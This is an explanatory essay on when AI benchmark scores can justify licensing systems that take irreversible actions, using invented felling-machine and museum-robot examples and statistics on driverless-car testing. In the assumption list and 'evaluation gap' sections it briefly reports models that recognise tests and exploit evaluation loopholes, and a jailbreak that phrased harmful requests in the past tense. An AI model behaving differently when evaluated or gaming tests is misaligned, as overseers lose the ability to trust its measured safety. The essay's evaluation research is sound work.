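# From benchmark scores to deployment licences for AI that takes irreversible actions

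## What a test score says and what a licence decides

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. A licence is an authority's permission for a particular system to act in the world. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks to the American defence research agency DARPA, which in the late 1980s, after years of disappointed expectations, wanted to know whether the research it funded was making progress. DARPA set researchers concrete problems with public data and scored their models on data held back from them. Benchmarks are now also used to evaluate the risks of AI systems, and *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the literature cites safety benchmarks as the most common way to do this.

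An invented example shows how much a test score can differ from a licence. A forestry company owns a machine that drives through a wood, photographs each ash tree and saws down any it judges to have a fatal fungal disease. The benchmark consists of 1,000 photographs that experts have labelled diseased or healthy, and the software labels 990 of them correctly, a score of 99%. The company then makes a deployment claim, a statement that a named system is acceptable for a named use under named conditions. It claims that version 4 of the machine is fit to fell diseased ash in fenced plantations, in daylight, with a supervisor holding a stop button. The forestry authority responds with a licensing decision, which permits, limits or refuses the deployment. (Other fields call this a permit, a certificate, an approval, a fielding decision or a release.) Felling is an irreversible action, meaning one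 whose harm nobody can undo or fully repair. Spraying a mark on the bark would be reversible, because a forester could scrub off a wrong mark.

The benchmark is useful because running 1,000 photographs through the software is cheap and harms no trees. Anyone with the same photographs can repeat the test or run it on a rival's machine. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, credits standard datasets with letting researchers quickly confirm or refute one another's results. A benchmark can also rule a system out. If the software mistakes one healthy tree in five for a diseased one in sharp, well-lit pictures, and those pictures are no harder to classify than trees in the forest, the authority can refuse a licence without a forest trial.

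Benchmarks are probably strongest at comparing models. Researchers once rebuilt ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure with new pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking held. A stable ranking helps a company choose between two models, but it isn't enough for an authority with a maximum error rate in mind, because the absolute error rates changed.

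The people who build benchmarks seem to know this. Li and colleagues interviewed only five developers of safety benchmarks, but those working in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) rather than published benchmarks.

### Validity belongs to a use

Educational testers worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on that meaning, not of the test itself. The same marks on a mathematics exam may be good evidence for placing a pupil in next year's course but poor evidence for judging the pupil's teacher. Messick used "score" broadly enough to cover realistic simulations, and objects as well as people, so the principle applies to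 a felling machine with little adjustment.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the principle into a procedure. Whoever wants to use a score first writes out the whole argument from the test responses to the proposed use, with every inference and assumption in it, and then asks how plausible each one is. More ambitious claims need more support. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) lists the three inferences that Kane thought any user of a standardised test must make:

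- Scoring: the experts labelled the photographs correctly and the rule counts the answers properly.
- Generalization: the software would do about as well on another 1,000 photographs of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: success with photographs carries over to standing trees.

Deciding to let the saw run is a further step. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, ranks the decision as the most important inference. It advises spending effort on the most questionable assumptions, which are rarely the easiest to collect evidence for.

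Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a given use of it is defensible. This dispute matters little for licensing, because the authority needs to know both, whatever it calls them. But Cizek's separation is a useful warning that evidence of what a score means does not show that a given use of it is defensible.

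Safety engineers set out an argument of this kind in an assurance case, which consists of a deployment claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For the felling machine, the claim is the sentence about version 4 and fenced plantations. The evidence might include the benchmark score, a field trial and the maintenance records. The argument explains why this evidence makes the claim believable, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the relationship as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with the assumptions A, imply the inference I. Without those assumptions, a benchmark score of 99% does not support any conclusion about how the machine will perform in the forest.

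### The six transfer assumptions

Six conditions cover most of what belongs in A when the inference is a deployment claim. The grouping is original to this reference and draws on the literature on validity and testing.

1. **The test measures what the decision turns on.** "Diseased" may not mean "should come down", and no photograph tests whether the machine notices a walker under the branches. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes a check: a benchmark fails if a system without the claimed capability can pass it. Software would pass the tree benchmark if the photographer happened to shoot all the diseased trees on cloudy days and the software had learned to recognise clouds. Whole subjects can also be missing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the capabilities named in the EU's AI Act. Hallucination, the tendency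 to make things up, took 61.6% of the relevant coverage. Evading human oversight took none.

2. **The tested system, with its people and controls, is the one fielded.** The benchmark tested software on clean image files. The company wants to field that software behind a muddy lens, attached to a saw, under a supervisor who may be watching six machines at once. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out how easily a shared noun hides such a change: the developer tests "the model", the customer uses "the model", and everyone assumes they mean the same object.

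3. **The test cases represent those that the system will meet in use.** Photographs from one county in July are a weak guide to a northern wood in November. The mix of cases matters as well as their variety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, multiply a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by how often that kind turns up in real conversations. The language model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, roughly a twofold difference. Weighted by real frequency, the difference is about sixfold.

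4. **There are enough independent trials to bound the rate of severe failure.** Ten errors in 1,000 independent photographs put the overall error rate somewhere between about 0.5% and 1.8%, at the usual 95% confidence. But if the photographer took twenty pictures of each of fifty trees, the evidence is closer to fifty trials than to a thousand. And if the severe failure is a tree falling on a person, the benchmark contains no trials of it at all. Even a long run without a failure gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

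5. **Behaviour changes neither because of the test nor after it.** A tree classifier presumably cannot tell an exam from a working day. Some language models can. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. There are duller causes too, such as a software update, or a supervisor who stops looking up after the third quiet week.

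6. **Somebody has weighted the errors by their harm and compared the result with a stated limit.** A score of 99% is the same whether the ten errors were diseased trees left standing, which an inspector may catch next month, or healthy trees felled. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Adding weights afterwards is legitimate but carries its own burden. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats test results combined with a reader's own values, or with base rates from deployment, as a new use that needs fresh evidence. The limit itself is not in the data. The authority has to choose it.

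Strength in five of these does not make up for weakness in the sixth. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's picture of a bridge, in which one failing span may be enough to bring down the inference. Reynolds raises a prior question, whether the spans meet. His principle is that warrant for one inference and warrant for a second do not add up to warrant for the two in sequence. Suppose the company has a photograph benchmark for version 4 and a successful field trial of version 3, run in a different wood with two supervisors. Even if both studies are faultless, the authority cannot tell from them, separately or together, how version 4 does with one supervisor. To join them, someone has to show that the system, the population of trees, the conditions, the outcome and the period match, or supply separate evidence for each mismatch.

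Reynolds gives a real example of a claim that did not follow from the evidence offered for it. Vendors of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools grounded their answers in retrieved documents. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI, the kind of system that can write, code and answer questions across many fields. They say that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, for three reasons. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they name, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, scores miss behaviour that appears with real users. In one study they cite, models that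 developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a model might fail. For example, researchers got past one kind of safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

The evidence in that report runs to December 2025, and a machine with one narrow job should be easier to test than a general-purpose model. Still, one of its findings bears directly on the sixth assumption. Mature safety-critical industries often hold systems to a numerical reliability threshold, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. So an authority may set a limit when nobody can show whether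 the system is under it.

### Why irreversible actions need more evidence beforehand

Suppose the authority licenses the machine only to mark trees with paint. Foresters follow a day later, scrub off the wrong marks and report them, and the company corrects the software. The authority can reasonably grant this licence on limited evidence, because the company can still fix some errors that testing missed. If the machine saws the trees instead, a report the next day may save other trees, but not the one already felled. The company therefore has to find and fix errors before release that it could have fixed in service with the paint machine. One way to do this is to run the paint version first and count its mistakes.

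Repetition makes the demand steeper than a high score suggests. If each action succeeds with probability *s*, and the actions are independent, then the chance that *n* of them all succeed is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − *s*ⁿ.

A machine that succeeds at 99% of its actions has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 actions, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. That chance is just under 10% for ten actions and above 99% for 500. To have only a 1% chance of any failure in 100 actions, the machine must fail no more than about once in 10,000 actions, a hundredth of its benchmark failure rate. A test on 1,000 photographs could not establish a rate that low, even if the software got every one right.

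For the paint machine, a 63% chance of at least one error in a hundred decisions means some scrubbing. For the saw, if every error fells a healthy tree, it means the company will more likely than not destroy at least one in its first hundred decisions. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the benchmark's 99% is the true rate per action in the forest, which depends on the first three assumptions.

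A further assumption is that errors are independent, which is often doubtful. Fog affects every photograph taken that morning, and fifty machines running the same software share its flaws. Reynolds warns that when developers replicate one component at high volume, a single unsupported step can become a repeated, correlated failure. In the extreme case, all 100 decisions are either right or wrong together. The chance of any failure then drops to 1%, but a failure affects all 100 trees, so the expected number of errors is still one. Someone can stop a bad run of painting and clean up after it, but a run of fast, irreversible actions may be over before anyone has looked.

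Refusing a licence isn't safe by default, because inaction can also cause irreversible harm. A diseased tree left standing can infect its neighbours, so an authority that waits for perfect evidence may lose the wood. The authority has to weigh the irreversible harm of acting against that of holding back, and the six assumptions apply to its evidence about both.

Sometimes a licensing decision is irreversible. The forestry authority can stop the machines by withdrawing its permit, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone may download, once its developer has released it. A regulator who learns of a fault after the release can't reverse it by withdrawing the licence.

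## When a score is enough to settle the decision

A museum wants a robot to move antique ceramic cups between shelves. Two manufacturers each offer one, and both robots complete 95 out of 100 pick-ups in a benchmark. When the first robot fails, it grips too loosely, so the cup slides a few centimetres onto a padded tray and the robot tries again. When the second fails, it grips too hard and crushes the cup. The museum should license only the first robot, but it can't tell from the scores which one that is.

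The robots are invented, but two formal proposals from 2026 address the difficulty they illustrate. In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, a May preprint, Mansouri and Arai work out when benchmark evidence settles a decision about a system. Reynolds's July audit deals with claims that rest on several studies, such as a benchmark result combined with a study of the people who check the system's work.

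### Systems that look the same on the test

Mansouri and Arai begin with a set S of admissible systems, which are all the systems that the authority can't rule out as the one it is assessing. An evidence map E assigns each system its benchmark results, and an action map D assigns each system the right decision, such as "license" or "refuse". Defining D requires the authority to have already worked out what it would do if it knew everything relevant about a system. The museum has done this by deciding that it tolerates drops but not crushing.

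An evidence fibre is the set of all systems that produce the same evidence. For a benchmark result z, the fibre is

C_z = {s ∈ S : E(s) = z}.

A fibre is pure if the same decision is right for every system in it, and mixed otherwise. The dropper and the crusher both score 95 out of 100 but need different decisions, so the fibre for that score is mixed.

The evidence settles the decision exactly when

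D = φ∘E

for some rule φ. The right-hand side means "run the benchmark, then apply φ to the results". So the equation requires a rule that gives the right decision for every system in S while using nothing except the benchmark results. Freiesleben and Zezulka include a decision rule based on scores in their own account of benchmark inferences. Mansouri and Arai show that a rule which is right every time exists if and only if every fibre is pure. The proof runs in both directions:

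1. Suppose the rule exists, and take any two systems with the same evidence. The rule receives the same input for both, so it gives the same output for both. Its output is always the right decision, so the two systems call for the same decision. Every fibre is therefore pure.
2. Suppose every fibre is pure. Then the authority can build the rule as a lookup table. For each benchmark result, it picks any system that produces the result and writes down the right decision for that system. It doesn't matter which system it picks, because all the systems in the fibre share a decision. The finished table is right for every system in S.

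This is elementary mathematics, and Mansouri and Arai present it as a standard argument. In practice, a critic needs only one counterexample, which is a pair of admissible systems with the same evidence but different right decisions. No rule based on that evidence is right for both.

Computing a more sophisticated statistic from the same benchmark results doesn't help. Whether the museum's statistician computes a weighted average, a confidence interval or a risk index, the result is a function of the evidence, h(E). If a rule ψ could determine the right decision from that statistic, then D = ψ∘h∘E, and ψ∘h would be a rule φ that works on the original evidence. The proof has already excluded such a rule. The museum's two robots have the same benchmark results, so any formula gives them the same index.

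More trials of the same kind don't help either. If both robots succeed 95% of the time, another 900 pick-ups will only give the museum a more precise estimate of that same rate for each. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an extreme case for software agents. A benchmark runs each model inside a harness, which is the software around the model, including its tools, memory and prompts. If the harness makes every decision that matters, and the scorer checks only the form of the submission and what the model reports about itself, then two models that fill in the template equally well get the same score, however different they are. One of the paper's own tests failed for a related reason. It was meant to compare the effects of different choices, but the models never chose to skip in 120 episodes, so there was nothing to compare, and a larger sample would not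 have fixed that.

Mixed fibres also arise in practice. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) reports a real-world case study in which models with similar predictive performance measured systematically different things.

Sometimes an authority can purify a fibre without running another test, by ruling systems out of S. If both manufacturers can show that their motors are too weak to break a cup, then no crusher belongs in S. But this method is easy to abuse, because an applicant who draws up S can make the score settle the decision by leaving out crushers without showing that they are impossible. The theorem is only as reliable as the list of systems considered possible, and for new kinds of machine that list is probably the weakest part of the exercise.

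### When a wrong decision costs little

Purity is a strict standard. A fibre with a thousand droppers and one crusher counts as mixed, and so does a fibre in which every mistake is trivial. Mansouri and Arai therefore give a version that takes losses into account. Write L(a, s) for the loss from taking action a on system s. The regret of an action is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best action for the same system. The evidence is good enough, to within a tolerance ε, if some action keeps the regret at or below ε for every system in the fibre:

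min over a of max over s in C_z of [L(a, s) − min over a′ of L(a′, s)] ≤ ε.

Suppose the museum expects to lose €1,000 in wasted time if it licenses the dropper, and €500,000 in broken cups if it licenses the crusher. If it refuses a robot, its staff will move the cups by hand for €3,000. The regrets are then as follows.

| Action | Regret if the robot is a dropper | Regret if it is a crusher | Worst case |
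|---|---|---|---|
| License | €0 | €497,000 | €497,000 |
| Refuse | €2,000 | €0 | €2,000 |

If the museum can accept a regret of €2,000, it can refuse both robots and stop testing, even though it will have turned away a good one. If the cups instead had to leave a flooding basement tonight and refusal would cost €200,000, both actions would have a large worst-case regret. The museum would then have a strong reason to learn more before acting, if there were time.

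Mansouri and Arai also define an average version, which weights each system by how common it is. The two versions can lead to different decisions. If one in a thousand robots with this score is a crusher, the average regret is €497 for licensing and about €2,000 for refusing, so a museum should license the robot if it goes by the average but refuse if it goes by the worst case. To use the average, the museum needs to know how common crushers are, which it can't learn from the score.

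### The price of the missing measurement

Splitting a mixed fibre requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose the museum borrows a dummy cup with a pressure sensor inside. Antique cups break at about 20 newtons. The dropper never squeezes the dummy with more than 4 newtons, while the crusher reaches 60. Adding peak force to the score as evidence splits the old fibre into two pure ones.

Mansouri and Arai call these extra measurements probes and assign each a cost. For any budget, they look for the affordable set of probes that puts the largest share of candidates into pure fibres. Plotting that share against the budget gives a completion curve. The completion cost is the smallest budget at which the share reaches a chosen level, such as 99% or 100%. If the sensor costs €2,000 to hire, the museum's completion cost for these two robots is at most €2,000. Another 900 ordinary pick-ups might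 cost more and would not change the curve.

*BenchCert*, Mansouri and Arai's software for such audits, takes a table of candidates with columns for the evidence and the right action. It lists the mixed fibres, calculates the share of candidates in pure ones and recommends the next probe. The public version comes with a toy data file. Somebody has to fill in the column for the right action. This is easy with an old dataset but hard with a new robot, because the right action is what the authority is trying to find out.

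### What the experiments found

Mansouri and Arai first tested the idea in simulation. Each simulated system could respond along eight dimensions, and the benchmark's four probes carried only three independent pieces of information about them. They then applied conformal prediction, a standard method that puts an interval around each prediction, wide enough to contain the true value in a chosen share of cases, here 95%. The intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the response that the benchmark measured, but 10.07% of the time for a deployment response that it didn't measure.

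Coverage on the deployment response rose to 94.91% when Mansouri and Arai made the intervals allow for what the probes missed. Their bound on the prediction error is

|Y − ŷ| ≤ δ + R·g.

Y is the true deployment response, ŷ is the prediction from the benchmark, and δ is the error on the benchmark. R is how far a system could vary without changing its benchmark results, and g is how strongly the deployment response depends on that hidden variation. Suppose the museum predicts a peak force of 15 newtons, with no benchmark error, and R·g is 8 newtons. The true force could lie anywhere from 7 to 23 newtons, and the cups break at 20, so the museum can't certify the robot.

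This is why a perfect benchmark result can leave many decisions unsettled. In another simulation, Mansouri and Arai set the benchmark error to zero and increased g in steps. At the largest value, they could certify a decision for only 45.4% of the candidates. They built these simulations to contain the problem, so the figures show how large it can get, not how often it occurs.

Mansouri and Arai used Tox21, a public collection of laboratory results on the toxicity of chemical compounds. They took the results of seven tests as evidence for deciding the result of an eighth, a test of cellular stress. They report that 97.9% of the fibres, or groups of compounds with the same evidence, were mixed, meaning that compounds in the same group had different results on the eighth test. Yet acting on the benchmark evidence alone led to a false decision only 1.19% of the time in their later trials, because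 a single exception among hundreds of compounds is enough to make a fibre mixed. A high share of mixed fibres therefore shows that exceptions exist, but an authority still has to ask how many there are and how much harm each would cause.

In those trials Mansouri and Arai compared two policies on compounds held back from the calibration. One always acted on the benchmark evidence. The other acted only if at least 50 calibration compounds had the same seven results as the compound in question and all of them agreed on the eighth. Otherwise it sent the compound for the missing measurement. (Even with 50 unanimous compounds, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.) The more cautious policy cut false decisions from 1.19% to 0.027%.

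The reduction was larger in JARVIS, a collection of data on materials, where false decisions fell from 20.3% to 0.128%. The evidence was a model's prediction of the energy released or absorbed when a material forms, and the decision depended on an electronic property, the band gap. However, the policy achieved this reduction mainly by deferring most of the materials for a further measurement. A policy that deferred all of them would have made no false decisions on the benchmark evidence.

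A fair comparison includes the cost of measuring. If the policy defers 970 of every 1,000 materials, it avoids about 202 false decisions but requires 970 measurements, which is worthwhile if a measurement costs less than about a fifth as much as a false decision. On Tox21, the policy avoids fewer than 12 false decisions per 1,000 compounds. If it deferred nearly all the compounds, a false decision would have to cost more than 80 times as much as a measurement to justify deferring. Errors in a routine chemical screen may fall far short of that ratio, but errors by a machine that can crush an irreplaceable cup would easily reach it.

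The results depend on a choice by the analyst, which weakens them somewhat. When the evidence is a continuous number, hardly any two candidates match exactly, so the analyst has to decide how close counts as the same. In Matbench, another collection of materials data, Mansouri and Arai certified none of the candidates when they sorted the predictions into 5 to 100 bins, but a median of 25% when they compared each candidate with its ten nearest neighbours. With 100 neighbours, the median was 5%. Ten neighbours all agree more often than a hundred partly because there are fewer of them, so an applicant could raise the certified share just by choosing small neighbourhoods.

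In a JARVIS experiment, a policy had to choose the next probe. The design was careful, because the policy locked in its choices and decisions before anyone scored them against the hidden answers. But few real authorities will have such an easy choice. One of the two options was a different calculation of the band gap, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the answer, and the other was a synthetic measurement that resembled the evidence already in hand.

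The larger limitation is that Mansouri and Arai tested only chemistry, materials and small image-recognition tasks, and none of their systems acted in the world. A compound doesn't change its behaviour when measured, and its correct label is in a public file. For a robot or a weapon, the authority may be able to learn the correct label only from destructive tests or accidents. The theorem still holds because it is a logical result, but there is no evidence yet that anyone can carry out the audit well for systems that act in the world.

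### Carrying a result to another place

The museum's scores came from a manufacturer's laboratory, so we also need to know whether they hold in the museum. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) treats this question formally. It defines transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a population where researchers can only observe.

Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment for each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, researchers can keep the Los Angeles effects and reweight them by New York's ages:

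P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

Here do(x) means setting the treatment to x, as in an experiment, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks New York. The same calculation applies to a robot handling cups. If the robot fails on 8% of thin cups and 2% of thick ones, a laboratory that tests equal numbers of each will measure a failure rate of 5%, but a museum where 90% of the cups are thin should expect 7.4%.

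The formula assumes that thin cups are equally hard to handle in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily this kind of assumption fails. Suppose nobody recorded age, so researchers use language skill as a stand-in, and the two cities differ in language skill. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the researchers may have to adjust the Los Angeles result. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, the researchers should carry the result over unchanged. The same data fit both explanations, so this is another mixed fibre, with causal explanations in place of robots. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition of an identifiable quantity has the same form as the condition above, since it requires any two models that agree on the observable data to agree on the answer.

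Pearl and Bareinboim's remedy is to draw the causes and effects as a diagram and add a marker wherever the two populations might differ. Anyone who leaves a marker out is claiming that the mechanism is the same in both populations, and a critic can dispute that claim. If every part of the diagram has a marker, nothing learned from the first population carries over to the second. Pearl and Bareinboim say such assumptions rarely appear in print because researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* uses causal models to examine when benchmark results generalise across contexts.

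### Joining two sound studies

Suppose the museum now adds a human check. A planning program proposes a grip for each cup, and a conservator approves or rejects the plan on a screen before the arm moves. In a benchmark study, 5% of the program's plans were flawed. In a separate study, conservators caught 90% of flawed plans. The museum multiplies 5% by the 10% that conservators miss and expects to damage 0.5% of its cups.

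Reynolds warns against this kind of step. His audit starts by comparing, field by field, the point where one study ends with the point where the next begins. The museum's two studies fit together poorly.

| Field | Where the benchmark study ends | Where the review study begins | Evidence the museum still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Planning program, version 4 | Version 5, with its gripper and screen | A test of version 5's plans |
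| Population | Factory-made cups | Antique cups, some of them cracked | Plans for a sample of the museum's own cups |
| Conditions | Complete scans of each cup | Partial scans in a dim storeroom | A trial with partial scans |
| Outcome | The grip would miss the cup | The grip would damage the cup | Scores for the same plans on both measures |
| Period | March | June to August | A retest on later cases |

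Reynolds uses an invented example from legal research to show the harm that a mismatch can do. A model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an application's drafts. Both findings are true, but the application also omits a decisive precedent from 20% of its drafts, and neither study measured omissions. A fifth of the final memos are therefore defective, a rate that can't be calculated from the 90% and 99% figures.

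Matching all five fields still isn't enough. Suppose the museum repeats both studies with the same two programs, the same cups and the same definition of a flaw. Each program makes 1,000 plans.

| | Flawed plans | Flaws that conservators catch | Cups damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with the lower benchmark score | 200 | 198 | 2 |
| Program with the higher benchmark score | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Both together | 250 | 225 | 25 |

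Conservators catch 225 of the 250 flaws, or 90%. They catch nearly all of the weaker program's mistakes, which are blatant, such as steering the arm through a shelf. The stronger program mostly errs by using slightly too much force, which is hard to see on a screen. The museum predicted five damaged cups per thousand for the stronger program but gets 23. After review, the program with the better benchmark score does more than ten times as much damage as the other.

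Reynolds expresses the trouble as a formula. Let B be a program's benchmark score, F whether a plan is flawed, and Z whether a cup ends up damaged. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_f P(Z | F = f, B) · P(F = f | B).

The benchmark study supplies the second factor, how often programs with a given score make flawed plans. The first factor is the chance of damage given both the flaw and the score, but the review study supplies only the chance of damage given the flaw. The museum can use that figure as the first factor only if the score adds no information about damage once the museum knows whether the plan is flawed. Here the score adds a lot, so the museum can't make that substitution.

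One could object that "flawed" was too coarse, and that separate categories for blatant and subtle flaws would have exposed a mismatch in the outcome field. Reynolds agrees and regards the finer category as a repair. But someone who understands grips and conservators has to identify which distinction matters, because a clerk comparing two forms won't find it.

The repair also needs the original records. If the researchers who ran the review study published only the figure of 90%, the museum can't split it by program. Reynolds uses data from an experiment that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions to show how much an average can conceal. Across 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the average score moved by a median of only 0.68 percentage points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven points.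 *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish results question by question, since the lack of such data worsens validity problems. Reynolds asks for a bit less. Where the records are private or too large to release, he would accept access in a secure setting or review by an independent auditor, provided that somebody can check the claim that depends on them.

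### Composition, convergence and replacement

When an applicant offers "a benchmark plus a local trial", it is worth asking how the two relate. Reynolds distinguishes three possibilities:

- **Composition:** the conclusion of one study is a premise of the next. The museum's multiplication was an attempt at this.
- **Convergence:** separate studies bear on the same claim, and neither depends on the other's result. A simulation and an engineer's inspection might both suggest that a gripper is gentle.
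- **Replacement:** somebody measures the final outcome directly, in the place where it matters, and no longer needs the earlier study.

Replacing the benchmark with a direct test is often the best choice. The museum could keep the program at one version, give the conservators their written instructions, run 200 of its own cups through the whole procedure and count the damage. A good result would support a licence for that procedure. It wouldn't show that the benchmark had predicted anything, because the program's score is the same for every cup and so can't explain why some broke and others didn't.

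Replacement is awkward for irreversible actions, though, because the museum can't let the robot crush antique cups to learn how often it does so. Reynolds notes that allowing a high-stakes system to cause harm to find out whether it is safe only shifts the burden of the uncertainty. The museum could use replicas, but then it has to show that replicas and antiques break alike, which reintroduces a join. Or it could use a shadow phase, in which the program makes plans while staff keep moving the cups by hand. This would expose bad plans without breaking anything, but it wouldn't measure how hard the gripper squeezes.

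Reynolds works through a replacement study for a law firm, using made-up results. The firm wants an AI application to draft memos for a lawyer to review. It decides in advance to tolerate defects in at most 3% of the final memos, and no citations that lead nowhere. It then tests 200 requests of each kind. For questions about termination clauses, one final memo is defective and the upper confidence limit is 2.35%, so the claim that the defect rate is within 3% stands. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two memos are defective and the upper limit is 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved and the firm needs more data. For questions about notice periods, 18 memos are defective and the lower limit is 5.90%, so the claim fails. Success with termination clauses can't make up for that failure, and none of the results cover next year's version of the software.

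A single overall score would have hidden the differences between these findings. With separate findings, the firm can license one use, refuse another and keep testing a third. But Reynolds admits that an applicant could exploit this by narrowing a failed claim until it passes. Writing down the claim and the pass mark before the test limits this but doesn't rule it out.

### Whether Kane already covered this

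Kane's argument-based approach already requires anyone who uses a score to write out their assumptions, including any link between two studies. It is therefore fair to ask whether Reynolds adds more than a reminder that two studies should match.

Reynolds has two replies. First, existing frameworks can represent the assumptions at a join but leave the analyst to notice them, whereas his audit has the analyst describe and check the join itself. Second, matching alone isn't enough. The two programs in the museum matched on every field, and the prediction was still wrong by a factor of nearly five. His formula identifies the missing quantity and shows when a substitute is acceptable.

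The objection seems logically right. Anyone who followed Kane's instructions completely would have to state and defend the assumption that conservators catch the same share of flaws from every program. Reynolds's contribution is more practical than logical, and it matters because usually nobody writes the complete argument. The developer knows which version it tested but not which cups the museum owns, while the museum knows its cups and conservators but not how the developer changed the software in May. Each can do careful work on its own part and assume that the other has checked how the parts fit together. Reynolds would have them list each assumption with the party able to test it, and a claim isn't ready if it depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

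Whether this audit improves decisions is unknown. Reynolds's legal results are constructed, and he says researchers should compare how evaluators perform with and without the audit. Audits in general also call for some caution. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a common kind of benchmark audit, in which the auditor slightly alters the test questions and measures how the scores change. They found that the conclusion could be an artifact of details in the auditor's own software that don't show in the published numbers. When they applied a six-point check to their own audit of two models and five benchmarks, none of its results qualified as confirmed.

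## Driverless cars and the number of miles needed

Road authorities have allowed driverless cars to be tested directly, on public streets, while researchers count the crashes. The museum couldn't risk a direct test with its antique cups. The cars do all the driving with nobody at the wheel, but only inside an operating envelope, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which a system is approved. Counting crashes measures safety on the road directly, so nobody has to show that a benchmark predicts it, but it takes a very large number of miles.

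### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a car drives n miles without killing anyone, and let p be its chance of a fatal crash on any one mile. If p never changes and the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

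p ≈ 3/n.

The same rule applies to any run of independent trials without a failure. If the felling machine had labelled all 1,000 photographs correctly, its error rate could still have been as high as 0.3%. To show that it errs no more than once in 10,000 trees, the company would need it to label about 30,000 photographs without a mistake.

Under the rule, to show that it matches human drivers, a driverless car must go without a death for as many miles as it would take human drivers to cause three. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing this test.

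### RAND's mileage figures

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to US roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

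The cars need the fewest test miles if they have no failures. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles the cars must drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that they are 20% better than human drivers.

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, given no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
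| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A failure rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion comes from the number of deaths needed for that precision, (1.96/0.2)² or about 96, divided by the death rate. The 11 billion comes from

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ)]².

H is the human death rate and λ is the lower rate assumed for the cars. The value 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99, and counts that large are needed to distinguish the difference from chance. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

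A larger improvement is much easier to detect. Two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles would show that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and cars that really cut deaths by 80% would have an 87% chance of getting that result.

The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.20 in 2024, according to a provisional estimate from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At the 2024 rate, the failure-free distance is 250 million miles. The test gets longer as human driving gets safer, because people then drive more miles for every three deaths.

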